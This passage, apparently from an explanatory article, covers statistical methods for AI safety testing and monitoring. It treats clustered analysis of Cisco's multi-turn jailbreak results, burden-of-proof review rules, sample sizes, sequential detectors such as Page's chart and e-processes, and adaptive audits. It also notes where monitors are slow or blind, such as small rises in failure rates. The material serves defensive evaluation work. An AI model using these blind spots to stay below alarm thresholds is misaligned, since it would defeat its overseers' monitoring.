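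A one-sided test at the 5% level requires the gap to be at least 1.645 standard errors above 15 points. GPT-5.2's gap meets that requirement only if the attacks are nearly independent, and it falls short at a correlation of 0.1. The evidence that GPT-5.2 does worse in Cisco's conversations than on its single prompts is overwhelming in every row, but it is uncertain whether the gap exceeds 15 points. The same is true of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, whose gap of 19.5 points is also 1.3 standard errors above 15 at ρ = 0.3.

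There is little evidence on ρ for attacks within a conversation, and the closest figures come from other kinds of repetition. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave less information than two independent ones. Attacks in a conversation differ from each other more than repeated ratings do, so their correlation is probably lower.

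The correlation also limits what repetition can add, according to that study. However many attacks a tester puts into one conversation, they count as at most 1/ρ independent attacks, which is 3.3 at ρ = 0.3. The average of 4.8 attacks already counts as 2.2. A tester who can fund more attacks should therefore start new conversations instead of extending existing ones.

Clustering matters in practice too. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on a reading test with several questions per passage. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

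### Resampling whole conversations

A tester can estimate ρ from the transcripts, which show how similar the outcomes within a conversation are. The most direct way to use the transcripts is a cluster bootstrap, which simulates repeating the test by resampling the collected conversations.

With 97 conversations, the tester draws 97 at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps all the attacks from each drawn conversation and computes the multi-turn rate for the new set. The tester then draws 2,006 single prompts in the same way, computes their rate, and subtracts to get the gap. The tester repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form the 95% interval. If the two arms share their goals, the tester should draw goals instead and include both arms' results for each one.

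Resampling whole conversations preserves any correlation between attacks in the same conversation and accounts for differences in conversation length. For example, if a test has ten conversations with five attacks each, and every attack succeeds in two conversations but none succeeds in the other eight, the success rate is 20%. Treating the 50 attacks as independent gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, while resampling conversations gives about 12.6.

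Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, looked for links between manipulative behaviour and dozens of measurements taken at each turn of 202 conversations between people and chatbots. When he pooled the turns as if they were independent, 81 links appeared significant, but only 47 remained significant after a correction that included resampling whole conversations. He also surveyed about 30 papers that report statistics per turn and found that 26 made no correction for dependence between turns. The exact share of false findings won't carry over to other data, particularly since the 202 conversations involved only five people.

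As those five people illustrate, conversations can resemble each other too. In an attack test, many of them may come from the same template, attacking model or human tester. The bootstrap should then resample the largest unit that the conversations share, if there are enough of those units. Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), 12,032 exam questions fall into 14 subject categories. For one pair of models, the correlation within categories was only 0.0002, but the design effect was 1.19, with a bootstrap range of 1.00 to 1.64. Fourteen groups are too few to estimate the correction much more precisely.

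Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues use a paired version of this bootstrap in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They compare conversations in which one model writes the early turns and another writes the last with the same conversations without a switch. Switching models changed the rate of fully followed instructions by between −8 and +13 percentage points.

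### Who has to prove what

When the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable gaps, the developer's decision depends on whether the gap must be proved acceptable or proved unacceptable.

A developer could order a review whenever the data rule out a gap of zero, but with enough data this rule flags differences too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside software that breaks a task into steps or passes it between several copies of the model. Over 60,112 graded answers, two of these arrangements lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant but fell within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance. With little data, even a dangerous gap may not be distinguishable from zero.

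Alternatively, the developer can choose a margin first and order a review only if the data show that the gap exceeds it. This makes false alarms rare, but an uncertain result never triggers a review. If Conley and Chang had run a quarter as many conversations with GPT-5.4 and seen the same rates, its gap would still have been 21.9 points, but the lower bound would have been only about 12, and the model would have escaped review because the test was small.

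A review policy can also reverse the burden of proof, so that a model gets a review unless the data show that its gap is below the margin. Drug regulators use this approach, called a non-inferiority test, for new treatments that only need to be about as good as existing ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses such a test, in which a method passes if the upper limit of the 95% interval lies below the margin. Under this rule, a smaller test makes a model harder to clear, so a developer can't avoid a review by testing less.

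The table applies these rules to four models in Cisco's data, with a margin of 15 points and ρ = 0.3. It also includes Cisco's own rule, which uses only the observed gap. The bounds are one-sided 95% limits, so each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| Model | Observed gap | Lower bound | Upper bound | Review if gap shown to be above 0 | Review if observed gap is above 15 (Cisco) | Review if gap shown to be above 15 | Review unless gap shown to be below 15 |
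|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 12.5 | review | pass | pass | pass |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 16.7 | review | pass | pass | review |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8 | 14.0 | 23.6 | review | review | pass | review |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 26.8 | review | review | review | review |

Claude Opus 4.6, which failed on 3.64% of single prompts and 16.20% of attacks, passes Cisco's rule and fails the reversed one. Its observed gap is below 15 points, but a true gap of 16 is quite compatible with the data. Even if all the attacks were independent, the upper bound on the gap would be about 15.5 points. The test was too small to establish that the gap is under 15, and the two rules treat that uncertainty differently. This does not mean that the model is unsafe or that Cisco made a mistake.

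With a standard error of 2.9 points, if a review required the data to show a gap above 15, a model with a true gap of 20 would escape review 47% of the time. If the data instead had to show a gap below 15 to avoid a review, a model with a true gap of only 10 would be reviewed unnecessarily 47% of the time. Cisco's rule makes each of these errors only about 4% of the time, but a model whose true gap is exactly 15 has a 50% chance of being reviewed.

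*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares similar rules for deciding whether an updated model may replace the current one. In one simulation with 32 slices of 512 examples each, the update's performance on one slice was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. A rule that released the update unless harm was detected let it through in 99.7% of trials. A rule based on the observed differences released it in 41% of trials, and a rule that required proof of safety on every slice released it in 2.6%.

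The 99.7% sounds worse than it is, because the harm in that simulation was barely over the limit. But the problem persists with serious harm when the data are noisy. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a case where the true loss is four times the tolerance and the standard error is twice the tolerance. The rule that blocks an update only if the data show a loss above the tolerance would still release it 56% of the time. The rule that releases an update only if the data show a loss within the tolerance would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

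When Zhang and colleagues applied their rule, which demands proof, to a public data set of digits, it rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy, because there was too little data to prove anything. The reversed burden of proof is less of a problem for a review trigger, since a model that fails it gets a closer look and not an automatic rejection. If the review means a day of reading transcripts, the extra false alarms do little harm compared with releasing a model on the strength of a small test.

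Failing to find a difference is also easy to misreport as showing that there is none. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. Two one-sided tests can support such a claim by together showing that the difference is neither above the margin nor below its negative. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) uses these tests to study whether a technique for speeding up a model affects its safety, with a margin of 3 points, the same number as Cisco's. To pass, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin, not just the observed difference. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. The two that didn't pass concerned capability, and both had an observed difference of exactly zero. The paper attributes this to the interval formula, which is unreliable for rates close to 0% or 100%, as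 many safety scores are. Exact or bootstrap intervals are often better for such rates, though a bootstrap cannot help when the model has no recorded failures.

A tester can also report the tightest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of score. For Claude Opus 4.6, that margin is the upper bound of 16.7 points. Readers can then compare it with their own limit, and the result would meet a limit of 20 points but not 10. Reporting this margin is a useful addition to fixing one beforehand, but it doesn't replace that step.

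### Several slices and several tries

Cisco's 3-point rule covers six slices at once, and whether this calls for a correction depends on the burden of proof. If a release is held when any slice has detectably worsened, each of the six tests could raise a false alarm, so the tester should make each one stricter. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes standard corrections of this kind, but they also make real harm harder to detect. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the corrected rule released the harmful update in 92.7% of trials with one slice and 99.7% with 32.

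If the tester must instead show that the release is safe on every slice, they need no such correction. A harmful release would have to pass the test on the slice where it is harmful, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are. But a good release also has to pass on every slice. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent slices, it passes all six only 26% of the time.

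Repeated attempts do need a correction. If a team keeps adjusting a failed model and retesting it on the same conversations, some version will eventually pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models, all slightly over the tolerance. Testing them all on the same data without a correction led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when the rule divided the permitted 5% among the candidates. The simplest precaution is to reserve a set of conversations for testing only the final version.

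### Points or ratios, one side or two

Under a threshold in percentage points, a rise from 1% to 15% counts as less serious than a rise from 40% to 56%. The first is a fifteenfold increase but does not trigger a review under Cisco's rule, while the second is a 1.4-fold increase and does. Points are the right unit for estimating harm, because a 16-point rise means 16 more failures in every 100 attempts whatever the starting rate. Ratios better show when a safeguard that works on single prompts fails in conversation.

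The gap and the ratio can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.5's gap is about half of GPT-5.2's (9.0 points compared with 18.8), but both models fail about five times as often in conversation. With ρ = 0.3, the 95% intervals for the ratio are 3.2 to 8.2 for Claude and 3.6 to 6.8 for GPT-5.2. These intervals overlap so much that the ratio gives no basis for treating the two models differently.

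Ratios are unstable when the baseline is close to zero. If a model fails on one of 2,006 single-turn prompts, a second failure halves the ratio, and with no failures the ratio is undefined. A ratio rule therefore needs a minimum number of failures in the baseline arm. A natural threshold for the ratio is the number of turns, because independent fresh attempts at the same goals can multiply a failure rate by at most the number of attempts. In a five-turn test, a ratio clearly above 5 therefore cannot come from the extra attempts alone.

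Cisco's 15-point rule flags gaps in either direction, so three of the eight models it flags are Amazon's Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models. Nova 2 Lite's single-turn rate of 34% deserves attention, but a limit on the single-turn rate would catch it more directly. A gap rule would also miss a model that fails 60% of the time in both tests. For testing whether conversation weakens a model's safeguards, a rule that flags only increases from single-turn to multi-turn is better. A large decrease is still worth a quick check of the test, since the two arms may be measuring different things.

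A one-sided test needs less data than a two-sided one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, at the 5% level with 80% power, takes 3,679 prompts per arm with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one. The tester has to choose the direction in advance, because choosing it after seeing which way the rates moved doubles the false-alarm rate.

A trigger should apply to each model and configuration separately, because even a two-sided rule can miss large changes in opposite directions if results are averaged across models. In a third arrangement that Gringras tested, which splits a question into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a benchmark for flattery and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The average change across the two models is an increase of only 1 point.

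### How many conversations are enough

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent conversations needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

| Baseline failure rate | Rate to detect | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 3,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,800 |
| 2% | 4% | 900 |
| 5% | 20% | 57 |
| 10% | 15% | 540 |
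| 10% | 20% | 155 |

A tester needs about 900 conversations per arm to tell 2% from 4%, more than nine times the 97 that Cisco ran per model. Distinguishing a 15-point gap from zero takes fewer than 60 per arm. If the baseline arm consists of single prompts, which take little effort to run, the tester can enlarge it and run fewer conversations. With 2,006 single prompts, about 700 conversations are enough to tell 2% from 4%. These numbers assume one outcome per conversation, such as whether any turn failed. If the tester counts several attacks in each conversation, the formula gives the number of attacks needed, which the tester must multiply by the design effect.

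Clearing a model under the reversed burden can take many more conversations, especially if its true gap is just below the margin. For a model with exactly Claude Opus 4.6's rates, testers would need about 770 conversations of the Cisco kind to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 15 points. For a model that failed on 5% of single prompts and 10% of multi-turn attacks, they would need only about 25, although the formula is rough for so small a sample.

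When a test finds no failures, the interval formula gives a width of zero, and so does the bootstrap, because every resample also contains no failures. The rule of three instead gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n for n independent trials without a failure. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 clean conversations. Cisco's 97 could at best have supported a claim of about 3%, even with no failures. For two sizes of public benchmark, Kaur gives bounds of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts and 0.14% for 2,100. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, a test of 520 prompts will find no failures 59% of the time.

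The trials must be independent here too. If all 466 attacks on a model had failed, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.6% if the attacks were independent and 3.1% if each conversation counted as one trial. Kaur applies the stricter count to adaptive attacks. In her view, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each chosen in response to the last answer, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed.

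## Watching the failure rate after release

A test before release ends in one decision. After release, a team can keep checking the failure rate as new conversations arrive, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. If a team runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on fresh data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95^52), even if nothing is wrong.

Testing the whole accumulated record at each check causes fewer false alarms than testing only fresh data, but still too many. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies in which there was no effect and checked each one 100 times as the data came in. An ordinary 5% test gave a false positive at some point in 37.6% of the studies. This is lower than the 99.4% expected with fresh data at every check, because successive checks share most of their data. Li (2026), in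 *Who Drifted*, tested what he describes as the industry's default for monitoring automated graders, a 5% test on a rolling window, repeated after every new observation. This test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in one data set and 67% in another.

One fix is to divide the 5% among all the checks, but the later tests then become so strict that they miss many real increases in the failure rate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers a scheme that gives the i-th check a share of 6/(π²i²), so that the shares never add up to more than 1, however long the monitoring lasts. The check in week 10 then has to run at a level of 0.03%, and the check in week 52 at about 0.001%. The paper shows that this scheme loses statistical power on accumulating data because it ignores the overlap between checks.

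Three older statistical ideas work better for a continuing stream of conversations. In the example below, the baseline failure rate is 2%, a rate of 4% is unacceptable, and the team grades conversations one at a time as failed or safe.

### Wald's test: two boundaries

All three methods begin with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the whole record is at a failure rate of 4% as at 2%. The ratio starts at 1 and changes with each conversation. A failure is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so it multiplies the ratio by 2. A safe conversation has a probability of 96% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower one, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

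Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (1945) stops and raises an alarm if the product reaches an upper boundary A, or stops and clears the model if it reaches a lower boundary B. The boundaries depend on the error rates the team accepts, for example a 1% chance of a false alarm (α) and a 10% chance of missing a failure rate of 4% (β).

Every record that ends at the upper boundary is at least A times as probable at 4% as at 2%. Added over all such records, the chance of an alarm at 4% is therefore at least A times the chance of an alarm at 2%. The team wants these two chances to be 90% and 1%, so it sets A to 0.90/0.01, or 90. Records that end at the lower boundary are at most B times as probable at 4% as at 2%. The team wants the model cleared 10% of the time at 4% and 99% of the time at 2%, which gives B = 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. In general,

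A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

The actual error rates differ slightly from the intended ones because each failure doubles the product, so the product usually overshoots the upper boundary when it crosses it. The false-alarm rate still cannot exceed 1/A, which is 1.1% here.

On average, this test takes about 350 conversations to reach a decision if the true rate is 2%, and about 510 if it is 4%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 950. This test needs fewer because it stops early when the results are clear.

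The test ends once a model passes, which is a problem for monitoring because a model that passes in the first week may get worse in the second. The team can restart the test after each pass, about once every 350 conversations, but each restart brings a new 1% chance of a false alarm.

### Page's chart: restarting at zero

E. S. Page's cumulative sum chart, from 1954, builds the restarts into the method. It uses logarithms, so that multiplying becomes adding. A failure adds ln 2, or 0.693, and a safe conversation subtracts 0.0206. If x(t) is the step for conversation t, the update rule is

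C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + x(t)),

and the chart raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. With h = ln 100, or 4.6, seven failures within 18 conversations are enough to trigger an alarm from zero. After a single failure, 34 safe conversations bring the chart back to zero.

The reset at zero keeps a long run of good results from delaying the detection of a later rise in failures. Without it, the sum would drift down to about −12.7 over 2,000 conversations at the baseline rate. If the failure rate then doubled, the sum would have to climb back to zero before it could approach the threshold. Page's chart never falls below zero, so it avoids this delay.

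The chart will eventually give a false alarm, so statisticians describe it by its average run length, the average number of conversations until a false alarm. In the example, with h = ln 100, the average run length is about 19,000 conversations, and a true rate of 4% triggers an alarm after about 480. Raising h to ln 500 increases the average run length to about 97,000 conversations but the delay to only about 690. A team that grades 1,000 conversations a week would then get a false alarm roughly every two years and still notice a doubled failure rate within a week.

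These figures assume that the baseline is known and the conversations are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a more general guarantee, which Lorden proved in 1971. If a team starts a new test at every observation, and each test has a chance of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length is at least 1/δ. At δ = 1%, this guarantees an average of only 100 conversations, compared with the 19,000 calculated above. A team should calculate or simulate the run length for its own baseline rather than rely on the bound.

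### The e-process: one limit for all time

The e-process in this example is Wald's product without the lower boundary and without restarts. The alarm goes off if it ever reaches 100.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the failure rate is above 2%, at odds that are fair if it is exactly 2%. At that rate, the average factor per conversation is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a lower rate, the gambler loses on average. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) gives the general definition: if the baseline holds, the expected value of an e-process at the time of stopping is at most 1, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop.

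Large values are therefore rare. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. If the chance of ever getting there were above 1%, the expected winnings would be above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance is therefore at most 1%. This is Ville's inequality, proved in 1939. For any error level α, it sets the threshold at 1/α. The 1% limit applies to the whole monitoring period, however many times the data are checked. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks at the data, a procedure of this kind with a 5% limit gave false positives in 2.2% of studies.

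The guarantee also covers past peaks. If the product reached 120 in March and fell back to 5 by May, the March alarm still counts, provided the team fixed the threshold of 100 beforehand. The guarantee holds even if the conversations are not independent, as long as the chance of a failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the baseline. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows this for a similar monitor.

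If the software rounds 0.96/0.98 to 0.98, the average factor at the baseline rises from 1 to 1.0004. After 5,000 conversations, the expected value of the product would be about 7 instead of 1.

The table compares the three methods, with α = 1% and β = 10% for Wald's test and an alarm at a ratio of 100 for the other two.

| Method | What it guarantees or achieves at a true rate of 2% | Average delay if the rate is 4% from the start | Average delay if the rate rises to 4% after 2,000 conversations at 2% |
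|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | about a 1% chance of a false alarm per decision | 510 (to a decision) | has usually stopped already |
| Page's chart | one false alarm per 19,000 conversations on average | 480 | 480 |
| E-process | at most a 1% chance of any false alarm, ever | 610 | 2,200 |

In exchange for its stronger guarantee, the e-process is slow to detect a model that gets worse late, because the gambler has lost nearly everything by then. Dividing the starting money among gamblers who begin at different times reduces the delay. For example, a new e-process could start every 500 conversations, with the k-th getting a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) so that the shares add up to 1. Their weighted sum is still an e-process and keeps the 1% limit. The fifth gambler begins just after conversation 2,000 with a thirtieth of the money, and has to multiply it by 3,000 to bring the sum to 100. At a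 failure rate of 4%, this takes about 1,000 conversations, less than half of the 2,200.

If a false alarm leads to a day of reading transcripts, Page's chart is the better choice because it is faster and a false alarm every year or two is tolerable. If an alarm means withdrawing the model from use, it is better to use a method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if it is somewhat slower.

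Li compared methods on real data, though the task was to detect changes in an automated grader. The current grader repeatedly scored the same 200 answers, whose human labels never changed, so only a change in the grader could shift the gap between its scores and the labels. One change was an actual switch to a newer, slightly more lenient model. An e-process detected the switch in 97% of runs on one data set and 83% on the other, with false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. The Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of Page's chart, detected it in 8% and 40%. Li had calibrated this detector's threshold on 60 extra streams to hold false alarms to 10%, and it stayed within that limit. The result reflects this calibration and streams of only 1,200 items, so it does not show that such charts are generally weaker.

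A mathematical guarantee can also fail if its assumptions don't hold. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed recorded forecast data through detectors designed to control the average run length. The detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting the number of alarms on clean data alongside the guarantee. A team can get this number by running the monitor on data from a period when it knows nothing changed.

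### Why a rise to 3% takes ten times as long

The e-process above assumes an alternative failure rate of 4%. If that is the true rate, failures add an average of 0.0277 per conversation to the logarithm of the product and safe conversations subtract 0.0198, for a net gain of 0.0079. Reaching ln 100 = 4.6 therefore takes about 580 conversations, or about 610 after allowing for the last failure carrying the product past 100.

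If the true rate is 3%, failures add an average of 0.0208 per conversation and safe conversations subtract 0.0200, for a net gain of 0.0008. The alarm then takes about 5,800 conversations, ten times as many as at 4%, even though the rise above the baseline is only half as large. The gain is so small because 34 safe conversations cancel one failure, and at 3% there are 32 safe conversations per failure, compared with 24 at 4%.

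The product shrinks on average when the failure rate is below about 2.9%. If the failure rate rose from 2% to 2.5%, the monitor would have at most about a 15% chance of ever raising an alarm. A team that gets no alarm for a year therefore can't conclude that the rate is still 2%.

If the team assumed a rate of 3% instead, each failure would raise the product by less (a factor of 1.5), and each safe conversation would lower it by less (a factor of 0.99). At a true rate of 3%, the alarm would then take about 2,100 conversations instead of 5,800. Since the team doesn't know what the new rate will be, it can compute a product for each of several assumed rates and average them. The average is also an e-process, because the expected value of each product stays the same when the true rate is the baseline.

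| True rate | Betting on 3% | Betting on 4% | Betting on 8% | A third on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,100 | 5,800 | product shrinks | at most 2,600 |
| 4% | 720 | 580 | product shrinks | at most 720 |
| 8% | 200 | 130 | 90 | at most 110 |

These average delays ignore the overshoot at the last failure, which can make them up to about a tenth longer. The mixture is never the fastest, because two thirds of the money is on the wrong rates. The best of the three bets therefore has to reach 300 instead of 100, but evidence grows exponentially, so this adds little delay compared with a single wrong guess.

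*Limits of Statistical Assurance* extends this idea by spreading equal weights over an even grid of rates from the baseline to 100%. This makes sense when nobody knows how bad an attack might be. But with a baseline of 2%, it wastes weight on high rates, since only about 20 of 1,000 grid points lie at or below 4%. A developer worried about small rises should give them more weight.

If the bets are on rates just above the baseline, the monitor will eventually detect even a rise from 2% to 2.1%, which hardly deserves a review. The bet should therefore be fair at the highest acceptable rate, which is the baseline plus the margin, rather than at the rate the team hopes for.

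*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) addresses the same problem in testing whether a system's stated uncertainty is right, for example whether 95% of outcomes fall inside its 95% intervals. The framework adds a tolerance band for small deviations and one-sided tests that flag overconfidence but not excess caution. It separates the choice of prediction, measure, hypothesis and testing procedure, so a team can replace a one-off test with a running e-value without changing the other choices. Valentin applies a fixed-sample test to weather forecasts and a one-sided e-value monitor to a robot's estimates of its own position. For a review trigger, such a check would suit a grader that gives each conversation a probability of failure, because a threshold on those probabilities is unreliable if they are systematically too low.

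### A baseline that is itself an estimate

The 1% guarantee assumes that the baseline is 2%, but a team usually knows the baseline only from a sample. If 40 of 2,000 conversations failed before release, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be 2.6%. If it were, the e-process would have about a 23% chance of eventually raising an alarm even though the failure rate hadn't changed.

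Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this by dividing the permitted error in two. They calculate an upper limit for the baseline rate, which is wrong with a probability of at most δ₁, and a lower limit for the current rate, recalculated as data arrive, which has a probability of at most δ₂ of ever being wrong. The alarm goes off when

lower limit of the current rate > upper limit of the baseline + margin.

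The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. Replacing the margin with a multiple of the baseline gives a rule based on ratios instead of differences.

With 0.5% for each part, the method sets the e-process's fair bet at the 99.5% upper limit of the baseline and its alarm at 200. With 2,000 baseline conversations, that limit is almost 3%, and detecting a true rate of 4% takes about 3,100 conversations instead of 610. With 20,000 baseline conversations, the limit falls to about 2.3%, and detection takes about 1,000 conversations. A large baseline sample is therefore worth collecting, particularly since the team needs to do so only once per version of the model.

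A monitor that uses a calibrated threshold needs new calibration data for each version of the model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated on one model gives no guarantee for its replacement. It also divides its false-alarm limit between monitoring and calibration. A fixed ceiling avoids recalibration, because a failure rate of 4% is as unacceptable in the new version as in the old.

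Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use any score between two fixed limits, such as a severity rating, and allows the risk to drift over time. When the risk drifts, the method tests the average risk since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late change. After 10,000 conversations with a 2% failure rate, a rise to 6% would have to last for another 10,000 conversations before the overall average reached 4%. To address this, they repeatedly start new tests, as Page's chart does. This again replaces a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm with an average time between false alarms.

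The alarm comes sooner when the rise is larger. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of such a detector is inversely related to the gap between the new risk and the old. In the e-process example, a rise to 3% takes 3.6 times as long to detect as a rise to 4%, even with the right bet for each.

### Choosing which conversations to grade

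The delays above are measured in graded conversations. People cannot read all the conversations in a product that has a million a week, and even automated grading costs money. If the team grades a random one in 20, the 610 graded conversations in the example come from about 12,000 conversations with users. On average, the failure rate in a random sample equals the rate in use, so the methods above need no change.

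However, a purely random sample contains few long conversations, and the model may fail most often in those. Suppose 10% of conversations are long and fail 11% of the time, while the rest fail 1% of the time, for an overall rate of 2%. If the team fills half of its sample with long conversations, 6% of the sample will fail, and a monitor set to a 2% baseline will soon raise an alarm even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

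The team can correct for this by weighting each failure by its group's share of all conversations divided by its share of the sample. This gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a long conversation and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a short one. The e-process then multiplies by

1 + λ × (weight × outcome − 0.02),

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe conversation, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1.02 and all weights equal to 1, this gives the original factors of 2 and 0.98. With the new weights, a failure in a long conversation multiplies the evidence by 1.18 and one in a short conversation by 2.82. The average factor at the baseline is still 1, so the guarantee holds.

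If the overall rate doubles to 4% because long conversations fail more often, this monitor needs about 330 graded conversations to detect the change, compared with 580 for a random sample. If the whole rise is in short conversations, it needs about 680. Oversampling long conversations will probably help when the team has reason to expect problems there, and the evidence from multi-turn tests provides that reason.

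The sampling rate can also change with the evidence. Li's monitor has an inexpensive grader score every conversation and sends a random share to a stronger grader. That share starts at a set minimum and rises towards 100% as the evidence approaches the alarm threshold. The test remains valid because each conversation's chance of selection is known and depends only on earlier results. Li tested the monitor by inserting an artificial decline into one topic. The adaptive rule cost 21% to 28% as much as having the stronger grader read everything. A constant sampling rate of 30% cost 43% as much but missed fewer declines. For the faintest decline, the adaptive rule did no better than a constant rate of similar cost.

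Developers can also combine human and machine verdicts, as the PPI++ method does for a single test. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends this to continuous monitoring. Suppose a machine flags 5% of 10,000 conversations. On 200 other conversations, it flags 6% where people find 3%, so it overcounts by 3 percentage points. The simplest version of the estimate subtracts those 3 points from 5%, which gives 2%. The method puts such estimates into the rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with confidence limits on both the baseline and the current rate. People have to label some new conversations in every round. As with PPI++, the error limit still holds if the machine grader is poor, but the alarm comes later.

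### Audits that follow the failures

A reviewer who finds a failure usually looks for more of the same kind. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid in this situation because they require that the choice of cases and the sample size don't depend on the results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that remains valid when they do.

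They test the claim that the system has no weak spot, because a sample chosen to find failures can't be used to estimate the average failure rate. They define a weak spot as a group that makes up at least 5% of cases and on which the system performs below a set threshold. If the claim is true, the system performs acceptably on every group the auditor could pick, so no way of choosing groups makes the bet profitable on average. The auditor can therefore pick each case after seeing all earlier results and stop at any time. At a 5% error level, the audit reports a weak spot when the e-process reaches 20.

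Zhou and colleagues also let an audit end in a pass. They run a second e-process, which measures the evidence against the claim that the auditor has found a weak spot by the end of a fixed search budget and will keep sampling from it. If this e-process reaches 20, the system passes that particular audit. They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget is used up. A pass implies that the system has no weak spot only if the auditor would eventually find any that existed.

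In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 science questions and simulated a system that answered well in biology and physics but badly in chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%, and the simulated chemistry accuracy ranged from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest. An automated auditor, which could check up to 250 answers, predicted from the text of each question how likely the system was to get it right. It updated its predictions after every answer and concentrated on the questions the system seemed most likely to get wrong. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

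The adaptive audits detected the weak spot much more often than audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance. The most powerful version estimated the failure rate during the audit and spread its bets over different starting times, which helps because finding the weak group takes time. An auditor who already knew the weak group could finish after 15 to 25 answers. When there was no weak spot, none of the methods reported one. But audits with fixed plans often passed a system that had one, so a reader would need to know how thoroughly the auditor had searched before relying on a pass.

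They also audited a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Its agreement with human readers was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the same version of the test again had the most power among the adaptive methods. The auditor was not given the categories, but it sampled the less accurate ones more often (correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency).

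Small samples were enough here because the gaps were large. If the threshold is 85% and the true accuracy is 62%, a well-chosen bet reaches 20 after about 19 answers. Distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 2% rate at the same error level takes about 380 conversations, even if the auditor looks in the right place from the start. For rare failures, an adaptive audit is most useful when it can find a kind of conversation in which failure is common.

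### Which changes deserve an alarm

A monitor can flag any change in the data or only an increase in failures. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue for flagging only increases in failures, because many changes in the data do no harm. They trained a small network to read clean images of handwritten digits, tested it on distorted ones, and set the monitor to raise an alarm only if the error rate rose by more than 10%. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting or skewing the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although this distortion seems the least harmful to a person.

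Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) say in *WATCH* that tracking the failure rate directly tends to detect harmful changes more slowly than methods that look at each new case individually. These methods rank how unusual each new case is among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler who bets that some ranks are more likely than others cannot expect to profit. The threshold of 1/α therefore limits false alarms here too, but the standard version of this test raises an alarm at any change, harmful or not.

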